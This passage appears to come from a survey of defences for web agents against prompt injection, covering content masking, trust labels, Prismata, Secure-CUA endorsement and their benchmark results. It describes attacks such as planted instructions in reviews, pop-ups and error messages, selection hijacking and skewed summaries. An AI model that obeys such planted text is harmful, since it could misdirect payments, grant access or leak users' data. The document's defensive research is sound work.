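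Automation could reduce the work but would again let page content influence the code the agent runs. A model that explores a live website to write the interface also reads its reviews and comments. A planted instruction could make it write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to the attacker, and every later plan would use that function as trusted code. Piet and colleagues suggest testing generated functions with prepared accounts, checking that each makes only the requests it declares, and having a person review them. They regard doing this across many changing websites as unsolved.

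Error messages are another channel to the planner. When a Baya program fails, the planner receives an error message and can rewrite the program up to three times. Chow and colleagues allow only messages that the trusted interface generates and that contain no website data, so an error may state that a quantity is missing but may not quote a product description. This relies on the website's operator being honest. The Alibaba Cloud case, in which the company put instructions for agents into its own error responses, would violate that assumption.

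Piet and colleagues accept that step-by-step agents remain better for websites that change often, for open-ended exploration and for tasks that cross many websites. A supplier's portal like the one Mira uses may have too few users for anyone to maintain an interface to it. If a program meets a situation it cannot handle, the runtime should not silently switch to a step-by-step agent, because that agent would again choose actions after reading the page. Piet and colleagues propose that the runtime instead stop and report the failure, have the planner write a new program from a fixed error code and the user's clarification, or continue step by step only after the user agrees and with reduced permissions, such as read-only access.

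## Can the untrusted parts of a page be hidden from the agent?

An agent that chooses one step at a time can handle pages it didn't plan for, but each step exposes it to whatever strangers have written on the page. A runtime could prevent this without losing the flexibility by removing the strangers' text before the agent reads the page. The runtime would have to identify that text, and the agent would still need a way to use it when the task depends on it.

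### One page, several authors

On an online shop's product page, the shop supplies the menu and the "Add to basket" button. Customers write the reviews and upload photographs, and an advertising company may fill a box in the margin just before the page appears. If the shop is a marketplace, outside sellers write the product descriptions. The browser draws all of this as one page.

Browsers already separate websites through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin reading pages of another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Many advertisements load from a different origin in an iframe, a frame that embeds one page in another, so the browser can tell where they begin and end. The browser can't do this for a review on a shop's page, because the shop's own server sends the review along with the price.

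*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. If the runtime trusts everything from the shop's origin, a crafted review can trigger a purchase. If it distrusts everything, the user has to approve every consequential action. The runtime therefore needs a trust label for each page element.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) treats content as untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it, wherever it came from. This includes customer comments and text that the site's own server fetched from another company.

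### Who could draw the line?

A site's owner knows best which parts of a page other people can write, and can mark them in the page's code. Google has started testing a related idea in Chrome with WebMCP, an interface through which websites offer functions to agents. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), a site should add an "untrusted content" hint to any function that returns text from users or outside sources. The hint applies to the function's output, not to regions of a page.

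Labelling the untrusted parts of a site seems to be little work for its owner. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A CSS selector is a short rule that picks out elements by their tag, class or attributes, for example every element with the class "review-text". A browser maker or an agent's developer could also write these rules. For GitLab, the researchers added the labels in a proxy, a program between the website and the browser. Someone has to maintain the rules, because a redesign can rename a class, and a rule that no longer matches anything leaves the text visible without warning.

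The browser can use the origin of content to decide what to hide from the agent. Nikolić and colleagues report that Chrome hides iframes from its agent's model when their origin is unrelated to the user's task. The browser or the user can also keep a list of sites whose trust labels are accepted. SPIDES, a system by Zverev and colleagues, treats everything on a site outside the user's list as untrusted, regardless of how the site's owner has labeled it.

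On a listed site, SPIDES treats unlabeled elements as trusted. Owners therefore don't have to label every button, but forgetting to label a single comment field exposes the agent to untrusted text. Treating unlabeled elements as untrusted would be safer, but it would hide menus and buttons on every site whose owner had not finished labeling.

A label also has no effect until a program enforces it. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested labels in a browser without enforcing them, deliberately letting detected violations through. Instructions planted in a function's description still succeeded in 89 per cent of cases, and instructions in its output in 48 per cent. When code stripped out material according to fixed rules, 25 of 80 attacks through descriptions and 2 of 80 through output still worked. Chrome for Developers recommends spotlighting for output that carries the hint in its guide for agent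 developers. The model still reads the text, so the label only marks where to apply a fallible defence.

### Placeholders and typed answers

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), the system by Nikolić and colleagues, enforces the labels by removing the text:

1. When a page loads, a script finds every element with an untrusted label.
2. The script hides the element's content and displays a placeholder, such as "id: merchant-name:3". It watches for text that arrives later and masks that too.
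3. The agent receives the page with the placeholders in it. It still has the layout, the menus and the buttons, and it can click a placeholder that serves as a link.
4. If the agent needs something from a hidden element, it names the element, asks a question and states what type of answer it wants.
5. A quarantined model reads that element and answers. The runtime passes the answer on only if it fits the stated type.

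The agent can ask for a yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one choice from a list it wrote. For a number, it must give a minimum and a maximum. A list can have at most ten options, and the agent can ask at most five questions about each element during a task. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before it answers, but the runtime never shows these to the agent.

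On Mira's portal, the comment about a new bank account would become a placeholder. Her agent could ask whether the comment concerns the March invoice and would receive "true" or "false". The sentence claiming the finance director's approval cannot reach the agent because it fits none of the types. Unlike the CaMeL-NOVA planner, the agent can still read the portal's menus and choose its next click after each new page.

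The limits on questions matter because even short answers carry information. Five questions with ten options each can distinguish 100,000 cases, which is about 16.6 bits, or roughly two characters of text. An answer that can be any whole number in a wide range can carry more, and an attacker who posts many comments gets a separate allowance for each. But to pass an instruction this way, the attacker would need the agent to decode a series of answers into a sentence, which it has no reason to do.

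*L3M* (2026) describes a stricter version for an agent that sorts bug reports. A program gives the report to a fresh model that has no files and no network access, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The answer can only be "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the model crashes, takes too long or replies with anything else, the program records "unclear". Even an attacker who completely takes over that model can only change which of the three words the agent receives.

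### What masking costs

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a mail service, a shop and a job board, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks, such as filtering for unread e-mails, need only trusted parts of the page. The other half, such as replying to Alice's e-mail about lunch, depend on text that masking hides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 attempted every task three times with and without masking. Masking did not reduce the share of tasks they completed in either half.

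The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of the undefended agent. About 15 per cent of the tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. These sites are the best case for the method because their builders also labelled every element correctly.

A harder test used the real GitLab software and 41 task templates from the WebArena benchmark. The masked agents solved most of them but gave up on four, which needed free text such as a contributor's name or e-mail address. The researchers then let agents request a written answer after declaring a task unsolvable. Before the agent receives the answer, a person sees the question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer. With this fallback, the masked agents did as well as undefended ones.

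The fallback makes protection depend on the person instead of the design. If Mira's agent asked what the portal's comment was about, an accurate answer would repeat the claim that the director had approved a new account. Mira might well approve that answer because it matches the comment, and the claim would then be in the agent's input. Designs that copy hidden text into a field without showing it to the agent don't need this approval.

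The security test used the 12 attacker goals that the WASP benchmark sets for GitLab. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them by giving the planted issues plausible titles and changing the user's task so that the agent had to read the issue before it could choose a reply. An automated attacker also rewrote three of the planted texts in response to the agent's failures.

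Claude Sonnet 4 completed the attacker's goal in 17 per cent of cases without a defence, 8 per cent with a warning in its instructions, and none with UCM. As with Baya, the zero follows from the design, so stronger attacks would not have changed it.

Zverev and colleagues ran a more demanding test of UCM on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites they built with correct labels. They assumed that the attacker could dictate the output of any model that reads untrusted content, including the quarantined model's answers. Under that assumption, between 4.6 and 6.8 per cent of 56 attacks succeeded against UCM across five agent models, because the agent acted on false answers of the right type. Zverev is a lead author of both the UCM and MicroNet papers, so the test did not come from a competitor.

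SPIDES blocked all of these attacks and completed more of the harmless tasks than UCM on every model. Its agent can ask to see hidden text directly, but the runtime then treats the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by that text and asks the user before any consequential action. On average, the agent needed 1.84 approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request, which is hard for somebody who sees several requests a day.

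### Labels from structure alone

Most site owners have not labelled the untrusted parts of their pages, so Nikolić and colleagues tried having a model infer the labels. Because a model that reads the page to find attacks can be misled by them, a program first removes the content. It replaces every text with its length (a forum title becomes "[text:length:79]") and also replaces link addresses and image names that users could have chosen. It keeps the tags, class names and nesting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads what is left and writes selectors for the regions that probably hold other people's text. It then has two more rounds to look for anything it missed.

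The researchers compared the results with their own hand labels. They grouped elements by tag and class, so that all comment bodies on a page would count as one group:

| Website | Correctly marked | Marked without need | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines both kinds of error. With *TP* for correctly marked groups, *FP* for groups marked without need and *FN* for missed groups, it is

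F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

The formula gives both errors the same weight, although their consequences are very different. The agent loses a little time asking about a trusted heading that the model has hidden, but if the model misses an untrusted region, a stranger's text reaches the agent unfiltered.

Each row of the table adds up to about 100 per cent, because the percentages refer to all groups that either the model or the researchers marked. On GitLab, the model therefore missed about 10.5 per cent of the untrusted groups (8.5 out of 80.9), not 8.5 per cent.

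UCM guarantees that no untrusted text reaches the agent if every untrusted element has a label. The automatic labels on GitLab don't meet this condition, but this doesn't imply an attack success rate of 10.5 per cent. A missed group might be a field that accepts only twenty characters or the body of every comment, and an attacker can look for one and write there every time. Since the same class recurs across the site, one missed group can expose the agent on thousands of pages.

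In a separate test, Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled one element, the issue description that contained the planted text. The attacks then succeeded in 6 per cent of cases. With so few attacks, this is hard to distinguish from the 8 per cent for an agent that had only a warning in its instructions. The researchers also conclude that one wrong label reduces UCM to roughly the level of a heuristic defence.

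Automatic labels are still useful as a draft for a person to check, and for sites that would otherwise have no protection. The three test sites are among the best-known on the web, and the model also received a short description of each, including examples of what users write there. A small supplier's portal, like the one Mira uses, would be a harder test.

### Prismata: labels that can only lose privilege

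*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) decides for each task which parts of a page the agent may see and which it may click, without help from the page's owner. For example, an agent ordering a bow tie needs the search box, the product and the checkout, but not the button that resets the user's password.

The DOM is a tree, so a single chain of containers, which Villa and colleagues call the critical path, leads from the root of the page to each button. For each button, link or form field, a model receives only the user's task and the critical path, and decides whether the control belongs to the task. A malicious review further down the page therefore can't affect the decision about the password button.

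The remaining danger is a stranger's text on the path itself, for example in a button inside a user's profile box. Prismata handles this with a second labelling pass that borrows from the Biba integrity model of 1977, a set of rules for keeping unreliable data away from reliable programs. The pass starts at the root and moves inwards one element at a time. The model labels each element using only that element and its ancestors, and the runtime fixes the label before revealing what is inside. When the model reaches a heading such as "Reviews" or a class name such as "review-card", it marks the whole region as user-written before reading any of it.

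An element inside a region can never have more trust than the region. For each element *e*, the runtime also takes the stricter of the two decisions:

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), parser(*e*)),

where "gate" is the decision about the task and "parser" is the one about the author. The lowest permission removes the element, the next lets the agent read it, and the highest lets the agent use it. An error in one decision can therefore do harm only if the other is wrong as well. Another model, which receives the task and nothing from the page, decides which kinds of author the task requires at all. Ordinary code then filters the page and rejects any click on an element that lacks permission.

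Villa and colleagues collected 5,664 pages with 90,408 pieces of untrusted content to measure how often a stranger's text lies on the path to a control. Only 1,086 of the pieces, or 1.2 per cent, had a control inside them, and in all but 94 of those a warning sign such as a heading came first. The researchers therefore put the remaining risk at about 0.1 per cent of all paths. However, an attacker would look only at the 1,086 useful places, and 8.7 per cent of those lacked a warning sign. Most of the 94 controls were ordinary links, and following a link should not change anything on a well-built site. Language models annotated the pages, so the counts include the models' errors.

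Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Test | Attacks that succeed: without | with Prismata | Tasks completed: without | with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
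| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Fake completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. Adaptive versions of the attacks, tried on 20 tasks, also failed. The agent completed only three in ten harmless tasks without Prismata and 3.3 percentage points fewer with it, a loss of about a ninth. Every attack in the table is a pop-up, which an agent hardly ever needs and Prismata can usually delete. The tests on WASP are weak evidence, since only one of 21 attacks had worked without Prismata.

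The system is also slow. In the 20-task runs, its own model calls took about 2,350 seconds in total, compared with about 1,780 for the agent's. It raised the cost from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused many earlier decisions, which it could do because pages on one site share most of their structure.

Security experts checked the inferred labels by labelling 20 pages by hand, which took about 20 hours. They would also have let through 93 to 99 per cent of the elements that were let through, depending on the model. The rest are the more dangerous kind of error, and an average does not show whether they include the password button or only harmless captions.

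Prismata and UCM fail in different ways. If the task requires reviews, Prismata lets the agent read them in full, so an instruction in a review reaches the model, and Prismata protects against it by removing buttons. UCM keeps the text from the agent but leaves every trusted button available. Prismata also works only on text, so an agent that uses screenshots would need another way to apply the labels.

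### What if the owner is not honest?

Owner labels protect the user only if the owner wants them to. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest owner, and argue that about half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of which belong to established organisations with a reputation to lose. They suggest a list of trusted domains, with weaker defences for all others. This is a reasonable starting point, but Alibaba Cloud placed instructions to agents in its error messages despite its reputation. Mira's supplier is also probably not among the 3,000 domains.

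Site owners who aren't criminals may also mislabel their pages. *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion of such labels among browser developers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. One participant pointed out that a publisher who doesn't want agents on its site would mark all of its articles as untrusted and all of its advertisements as trusted. He saw no way around this, because the publisher's incentives differ from the reader's. Another participant described a shop that marks the real price as unsafe and shows agents a "safe" button with a higher price.

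The browser could counter part of this by letting an owner's label lower trust but never raise it, so that an advertisement in a foreign iframe stays untrusted even if the publisher labels it as trusted. That doesn't help when the publisher serves the advertisement as ordinary text from its own server. It also doesn't stop a publisher from marking everything as untrusted, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe. One participant compared that case to DRM, the technology that stops customers from copying films.

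Even an honest owner would have trouble deciding how to label advertisements. Someone at the meeting observed that a person planning a trip may want the agent to notice a discounted flight but not a banner that says the computer has a virus. The right label depends on the user's task, which the owner doesn't know. W3C's draft note *Web User Agents* (2026) describes a user agent, such as a browser, as software that works for its user. If so, the browser should treat the owner's labels as useful evidence but make the decision itself.

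One participant objected to hiding anything, arguing that agents should never receive something different from what people see because nobody could then diagnose an attack. This is a strong argument against sites that serve special pages to agents, but a weaker one against masking in the user's own software, because the runtime has both versions and can store them side by side.

### A seller's listing, a forwarded document and a desktop program

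Labels work best on a page that is mostly the owner's text, with a few comment boxes. On a marketplace, third parties write the text that matters most, such as the hotels' and hosts' listings on Booking.com. In Nikolić and colleagues' illustration of that site, the masks cover the hotels' names, descriptions and pictures. The agent then has a page of placeholders and must ask the same question about each one, for example whether the room has a kitchen.

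Some fields on a listing don't fit either category. A seller chooses the price, but the marketplace checks that it is a number and charges that amount at checkout, so the agent can rely on it. The seller also chooses the words "official store", which the marketplace may never check. Prismata has a separate class for sellers, between the site's developers and ordinary users. This makes it possible to remove customers' comments and keep the listings, but it doesn't show whether a particular sentence in a listing is true.

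Under the definition of untrusted content used here, whether a document is trusted depends on who wrote it, even if someone else passes it on. If Mira drags the supplier's PDF into the chat with her agent and writes "please deal with this", the PDF remains untrusted because she didn't write it. SPIDES lets such documents carry their own labels. In its tests, the researchers supplied login details as a trusted document, which is right for a note that the user wrote herself but would be wrong for an invoice.

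A runtime usually can't tell trusted text from untrusted text in an attachment, so it should assume that the attachment is untrusted until the user says otherwise. A forwarded e-mail contains both, with Mira's sentence at the top and the supplier's text below. The mail headers show who sent the outer message, but the quoted part is plain text that anyone along the way could have edited. Typed questions, such as one that must return the invoice total as a number, still work on such a file.

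Desktop programs are the hardest case, because neither UCM nor Prismata has anything to attach its labels to. Choudhary and colleagues define their own masking for any graphical interface, but they assume that the runtime already knows which parts are untrusted. In a browser, the DOM supplies this information. A desktop program may offer an accessibility tree, but the tree does not record who wrote the text in it. In a mail program's tree, the folder name "Inbox" and a stranger's subject line can both appear as list items.

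Developers could write rules for each common program, such as treating everything in a particular mail client's message pane as untrusted. These rules could rely on the accessibility tree if the program builds it consistently. Remote-desktop windows and programs that draw their own interface expose only pixels, as do web pages that paint their text on a canvas, which is a single element in the DOM. For these, the runtime can only label the whole window. If it masks the window as untrusted, the agent can see nothing and would need a plan written in advance.

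### Selection hijacking

If the quarantined model can only give answers of a fixed type, such as yes or no, a stranger can't use it to send the agent a sentence but can still cause a false "yes". Nikolić and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play an attacker who controls every answer from the quarantined model and look for ways to do damage on GitLab. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail at its task. Two were more serious, and both exploited a choice between hidden candidates.

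In one attack, the user asks the agent to invite Marko as a guest to the project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent because users choose them, so it goes down the list and asks a quarantined model whether each project is called "dotfiles". An attacker has placed a project higher in the list, with a name that misleads the model into answering "true". The agent stops there and invites Marko to the wrong project. In the other attack, the attacker registers a username that begins with the same letters as a colleague's. It appears in the search results, and the agent gives the attacker access to the project.

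This is called selection hijacking. It resembles branch steering, where false content makes a plan take a legitimate branch at the wrong moment. Chow and colleagues compare this family of attacks to data-only attacks on ordinary software, in which the attacker changes the values a program uses but not its instructions. Choudhary and colleagues similarly criticize masking in general because it limits what an agent sees, but not necessarily how it uses the answers.

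These attacks require the attacker to guess the task and get a candidate onto the list. Nikolić and colleagues propose that the agent ask about all candidates at once and treat two positive answers as a sign of tampering. This works if the genuine item is on the same page, but if it is on the next page, the agent gets only one positive answer, for the false item.

If the user has given an exact name, such as "dotfiles", ordinary code can compare it with the hidden text character by character. This is a stronger protection because no model has to judge anything. If two people have projects of that name, the code finds both and the runtime can ask the user which one she meant. Exact matching doesn't work for a request like "the repository with the website code", which needs interpretation.

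Selection hijacking can break the rule that content may only inform a proposal. The user fixed the project when she named it, so a page that changes the project overrides her choice. Payments carry the same risk. One of the UCM test tasks is to send 100 dollars to a shop and find its account number among past transactions. An account number made up of digits is a valid whole number, so if the agent asks for it as a whole number, whoever controls the answer could choose who gets the money.

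### Skewed summaries

Suppose the user asks the agent to choose the best-reviewed bow tie. An attacker can influence the choice without contradicting the request. For example, a review might contain an instruction to report all reviews of that product as positive and all reviews of its competitors as negative.

UCM limits the effect by putting each review to the quarantined model separately, without any memory of the others. The instruction can then corrupt the answer about its own review, but not the answers about the rest. If each answer is a number between *a* and *b*, and an attacker controls *k* of *n* reviews, the average can move by at most

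*k*(*b* − *a*) / *n*.

On a scale of 1 to 5, two hostile reviews out of 40 can move a product's average by up to 0.2 of a star. That is too little to overturn a full-star lead, but enough to change the order of two products that are 0.1 apart. If a product has only three reviews, one hostile review among them can move the average by more than a star.

The bound depends on how finely the owner labels the page. If all the reviews are in one hidden element, a single question covers them all, and one review can determine the entire answer. Labels that keep instructions away from the agent may therefore still be too coarse to protect a summary.

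The bound also doesn't cover reviews that contain no instruction. If somebody buys two hundred fake reviews, the quarantined model will correctly report that they are positive. Villa and colleagues exclude this from Prismata's aims as an older problem for the platform's moderators. UCM's automatic labels have the same problem, because the labelling model is instructed to leave the platform's own scores and counts visible, including average ratings calculated from the scores of real or fake customers.

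Agents may even make the problem worse. A participant at the W3C meeting said that people differ in what persuades them, but many users share the same agent, so a phrase that works on it once can work for all of them. An agent that pays slightly too much for a sweater has still done only what the user allowed. Another participant accepted this but found it far less alarming than a shop, or a stranger writing a review there, that could read the user's e-mail. Masking roughly accepts the first risk to reduce the second.

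## How can hidden content fill in a value without choosing the action?

Masking doesn't limit how the agent uses the answers about hidden text, and some tasks need the hidden text itself. For example, to copy a customer's review into a shop's product description, the agent needs the review's text, not just a yes, a date or a number. Secure-CUA, which Choudhary and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses both problems. Before the agent gets anything from the hidden content, a model that can't see that content lists which values to take from it and where each one may go.

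### Endorsement

The idea comes from information-flow security, which studies how data in one part of a program can influence another. Askarov and Myers distinguish trusted from untrusted data in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011). The strictest policy, noninterference, prevents untrusted data from having any effect on trusted data. They consider this too rigid because many programs that people regard as secure need exceptions.

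One published example is a server that must not release new data before a certain time, but learns the time from the person who asks. If the server accepts any time it receives, that person can get the data early. A reasonable policy is to accept only times that have already passed. The server checks the value and, if it passes, treats it as trusted. This step is called endorsement, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines as treating information as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it.

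Every endorsement gives an attacker some influence, so its designer has to limit that influence. Choudhary and colleagues use what they call bounded endorsement, which specifies what information the agent may take from untrusted content and how it may use that information. The system fixes this specification using only trusted material, before it obtains any of the values.

### Two requirements for every step

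Suppose Bob, who runs an online shop, tells his agent to copy a review word for word into a product's Description field. The page shows the review, an advertisement and a form with Title and Description fields. The reviewer has added a sentence telling the reader to paste the review into Title instead. The agent may follow that sentence and decide to type into Title. Or it may correctly choose Description but click inside Title because the advertisement misled it.

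Choudhary and colleagues define one requirement against each failure. Let *R* be the user's request, *H* the agent's history, *s* the trusted part of the screen and *c* the untrusted part. Generation integrity concerns the choice of action. It requires that, for every possible *c*,

Generate(*R*, *H*, *s*, *c*) = build(*s*, extract(*c*)).

Here "extract" takes values from the untrusted content and "build" turns them into an action. Only trusted material determines what these two functions are. In Bob's case, "extract" returns the text of the review, and "build" always returns the action of typing that text into Description. The reviewer therefore determines the text the agent types but not the field it types into.

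A list of permitted actions would not be enough to stop the reviewer from choosing which field the agent edits. If Bob allows his agent to edit both fields, a runtime that only checks permissions would accept an edit to either one. In principle, Bob's request permits only the Description field, but a runtime seldom has a rule that precise for every request.

Grounding integrity concerns the click. Let *a* be the chosen action, *d* the object on the screen that *a* describes, and "Target" the object that the agent's commands actually affect. For every possible *c*,

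Target(Ground(*a*, *s*, *c*)) = Target(Ground(*a*, *s*)) = *d*.

The first equality means that untrusted content doesn't affect where the click lands, and the second means that the click lands on the right object. The fake moderator notice violated this requirement by turning an upvote into a downvote on another post, although the agent's plan stayed the same.

Masking can provide the first equality because text can't influence a model that never receives it. Masking can't provide the second because a model may click the wrong field even on a page with no attacker, so Choudhary and colleagues have to assume that the model locates targets accurately.

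### What the theorem guarantees

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if both requirements hold at every step, and the runtime executes only the commands that grounding returns, then untrusted content can influence the agent's actions only as the endorsements permit. This holds for every finite run, even if the attacker knows how the system works and changes the content after watching each step. The proof is by induction. If the first *t* steps meet the requirements, step *t* + 1 does too, because the requirements cover all possible untrusted content, including content the attacker wrote in response to earlier steps.

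The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The runtime knows which parts of the screen are untrusted, and those parts include everything an attacker can write.
- The application's own interface is honest.
- The browser, the runtime and the program interpreter work correctly.
- The model that locates targets finds the right ones.

None of these assumptions requires a model to resist persuasion, so the theorem applies even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model that reads the review.

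The theorem does not show that an endorsement is wise. If the model writes a program that copies an account number from a web page into a payment form, the run satisfies generation integrity because the program permitted the copy. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal account of information flow in agents, an endorsement is as trustworthy as the planner that writes it if the planner never receives untrusted data. In this calculus, an endorsement in code built from untrusted data has no effect.

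However, that safeguard covers each endorsement separately, and an attacker may gain more influence through a chain of them. This is possible when an agent works one step at a time. For example, a false "yes" might lead it to open the wrong order, and at the next step it would correctly copy a value from that order.

### One step, from masking to execution

Choudhary and colleagues call the small program for each action an action transaction. A step proceeds as follows:

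1. **Mask.** A browser extension covers the untrusted regions of the screenshot with numbered boxes and removes their text from the accessibility tree. Each box carries a tag with a few properties, such as the kind of element and whether it is clickable.
2. **Write the program.** A model called the actuator receives the request, the masked screen and a history without any hidden values. It writes a program that produces exactly one action.
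3. **Validate.** The runtime accepts only a small part of the Python language, without imports or new functions. The program must spell out its questions and the descriptions of its targets as fixed text.
4. **Query.** An interpreter runs the program and sends each question to a quarantined model. This model receives a screenshot that shows only the region in question and any masked region around it. It does not receive Bob's request. The runtime checks that the answer has the type that the program declared.
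5. **Produce the action.** The interpreter follows the program's branches until it reaches an action.
6. **Locate the target.** A grounding model receives the masked screen and a description such as "the Description field", and returns coordinates. The runtime checks that there is an editable field at that point.
7. **Insert the hidden text.** Only now does the runtime put the review into the typing command.
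8. **Execute.** The runtime clicks the field, replaces its contents with the review and takes a new observation.

For Bob's task, the program could be as short as this:

```
review = query(7, "What is the exact text of this review?", str)
emit(Type("the Description field", review))
```

The variable `review` contains an opaque reference to the review's text, which only the runtime can look up. The program may store the reference for a later step, type the text into a field or return it to the user as the final answer. It may also compare the text with a fixed phrase, but it learns only whether they match. It can't add the text to another string or use it to describe a target. The program can calculate with numbers and branch on yes-or-no answers, but a date that arrives as text stays hidden behind a reference.

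Secure-CUA applies the hidden variables of Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, to a graphical interface. There, it must also hide the text from the model that finds the field.

Once the agent has typed the review into the form, the next screenshot would show it to the actuator. The runtime therefore marks the field as protected before inserting the text, and later masks any element in which the same text appears. The history records that the agent typed something but omits the text.

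A page can also change after the actuator has seen it, for example when an advertisement loads and pushes the form down. The runtime checks that the page still matches the one the actuator wrote its program for, and checks again just before acting. If the page has changed, the runtime rejects the step and the actuator writes a new program for the new screen, so the system doesn't need a plan that anticipates every cookie banner. If something fails after the browser has begun to act, the runtime can't undo the action, so it warns the actuator that the step may have taken effect.

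A little information about the hidden content still reaches the actuator. The tags include the text's approximate length, which the text's author controls, and the actuator's next view shows which action the program chose. Neither is a practical way to pass on a written instruction.

The quarantined model is a larger weakness because it transcribes the text, and an instruction in the review could make it return different words. This hardly matters to Bob, since the reviewer could have written those words anyway. It matters more when the agent is looking for one item in a list, because an attacker could still hijack the selection. Even if the program checks that each answer exactly matches the name in the user's request, an attacker's link could mislead the model into reporting that name.

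### The invoice total

If the runtime masks the whole of Mira's invoice, the actuator can write the same comparison as a fixed plan would, with *z* as the total that the quarantined model returns:

build(*s*, *z*) = "open the payment form" if *z* = 2,480, and "stop and report a mismatch" otherwise.

When the agent fills in the form, the program should type 2,480 from Mira's request instead of passing on *z*. Both versions satisfy generation integrity, but if the program passes on *z* and the quarantined model returns 24,800, the agent enters 24,800. If the program only compares *z* with 2,480, a false answer can stop a payment that should go ahead or allow one that should stop, but it can't change the amount. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not guarantee correct answers.

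*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) generalises this as robust endorsement, which requires that the value being checked can't influence the expectation it has to meet or the procedure that checks it. An attacker can then make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted. For example, if the right package is "termcolor", which prints coloured text, asking a second model whether a name belongs to that package isn't robust, because the name itself could contain an instruction to that model. The system in the paper instead compares a value with the user's instruction, what the planner knew beforehand, a short list of alternatives from trusted sources, or a required type and constraint.

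Requiring an exact amount is a stronger check than setting a limit. If only 2,480 is acceptable, the attacker cannot choose the value, but if the limit is 5,000, the attacker can choose any number below it. Mira's purchase order makes the exact check possible. A request to pay the amount on the electricity bill gives no number to check against, so the user would have to set a limit or confirm the amount. Nikolić and colleagues also point to policies for particular actions and user confirmation as the usual protection against false values. Even a matching total does not prove that the invoice is genuine, since a forger who knows about the order can print the right amount. The recipient of the payment also has to be checked separately.

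Endorsement also does not protect secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. Information counts as leaked only if the injection reveals it and the reference agent would not. If the planner never sees untrusted content, an injection can only corrupt an answer. But the attacker may make that answer depend on everything in the query, including secrets, and if the plan then sends the answer to someone, it sends them too.

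Secure-CUA limits this risk because each query shows the quarantined model a small part of the screen and none of the agent's history. The risk is greater when one masked region contains both a stranger's text and private information, as a long e-mail thread might. If the user asks the agent to publicly post a sentence from the stranger's message, the quarantined model could return a private sentence from the same thread instead.

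### Task success and cost

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks, 100 each from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab. They ran every task with five random seeds on each of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for a total of 6,000 Secure-CUA runs. They compared it with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, their name for the fixed-plan design of Foerster and colleagues.

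| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 55.12% | about 375,000 | about 141 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |
| CaMeL-CUA | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |

Secure-CUA used 10.3 per cent more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. The extra time is plausible for a system that makes separate model calls to write the program, answer its queries and find the target. The researchers suggest running independent queries in parallel to reduce it. Seven minutes may be acceptable for a task that Mira leaves running in the background, but few people would want to watch the screen for that long.

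The overall averages differ by 1.57 percentage points, but this hides large differences between models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA completed more tasks than the undefended agent on all four sites, by as much as 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among several models leaves each with less to process. With Claude Opus 5, the success rate fell by up to 13.4 points on one site. Token use hardly changed for Claude, fell slightly for Gemini and rose by about half for GPT-5.6 Sol.

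The comparison with CaMeL-CUA probably exaggerates the advantage of planning one step at a time. Foerster and colleagues developed CaMeL-CUA on OSWorld's desktop tasks, and Chow and colleagues left it out of their own comparison because it had no integration with WebArena. In the Secure-CUA tests, CaMeL-CUA had to use GPT-5 to write a single program for the whole task and could not revise it, whereas Secure-CUA could write up to 50 programs per task. Still, CaMeL-CUA's score of 13 per cent is close to the 15 per cent that Foerster and colleagues reported for one try across OSWorld with a small model, so the change of benchmark doesn't fully explain the low score.

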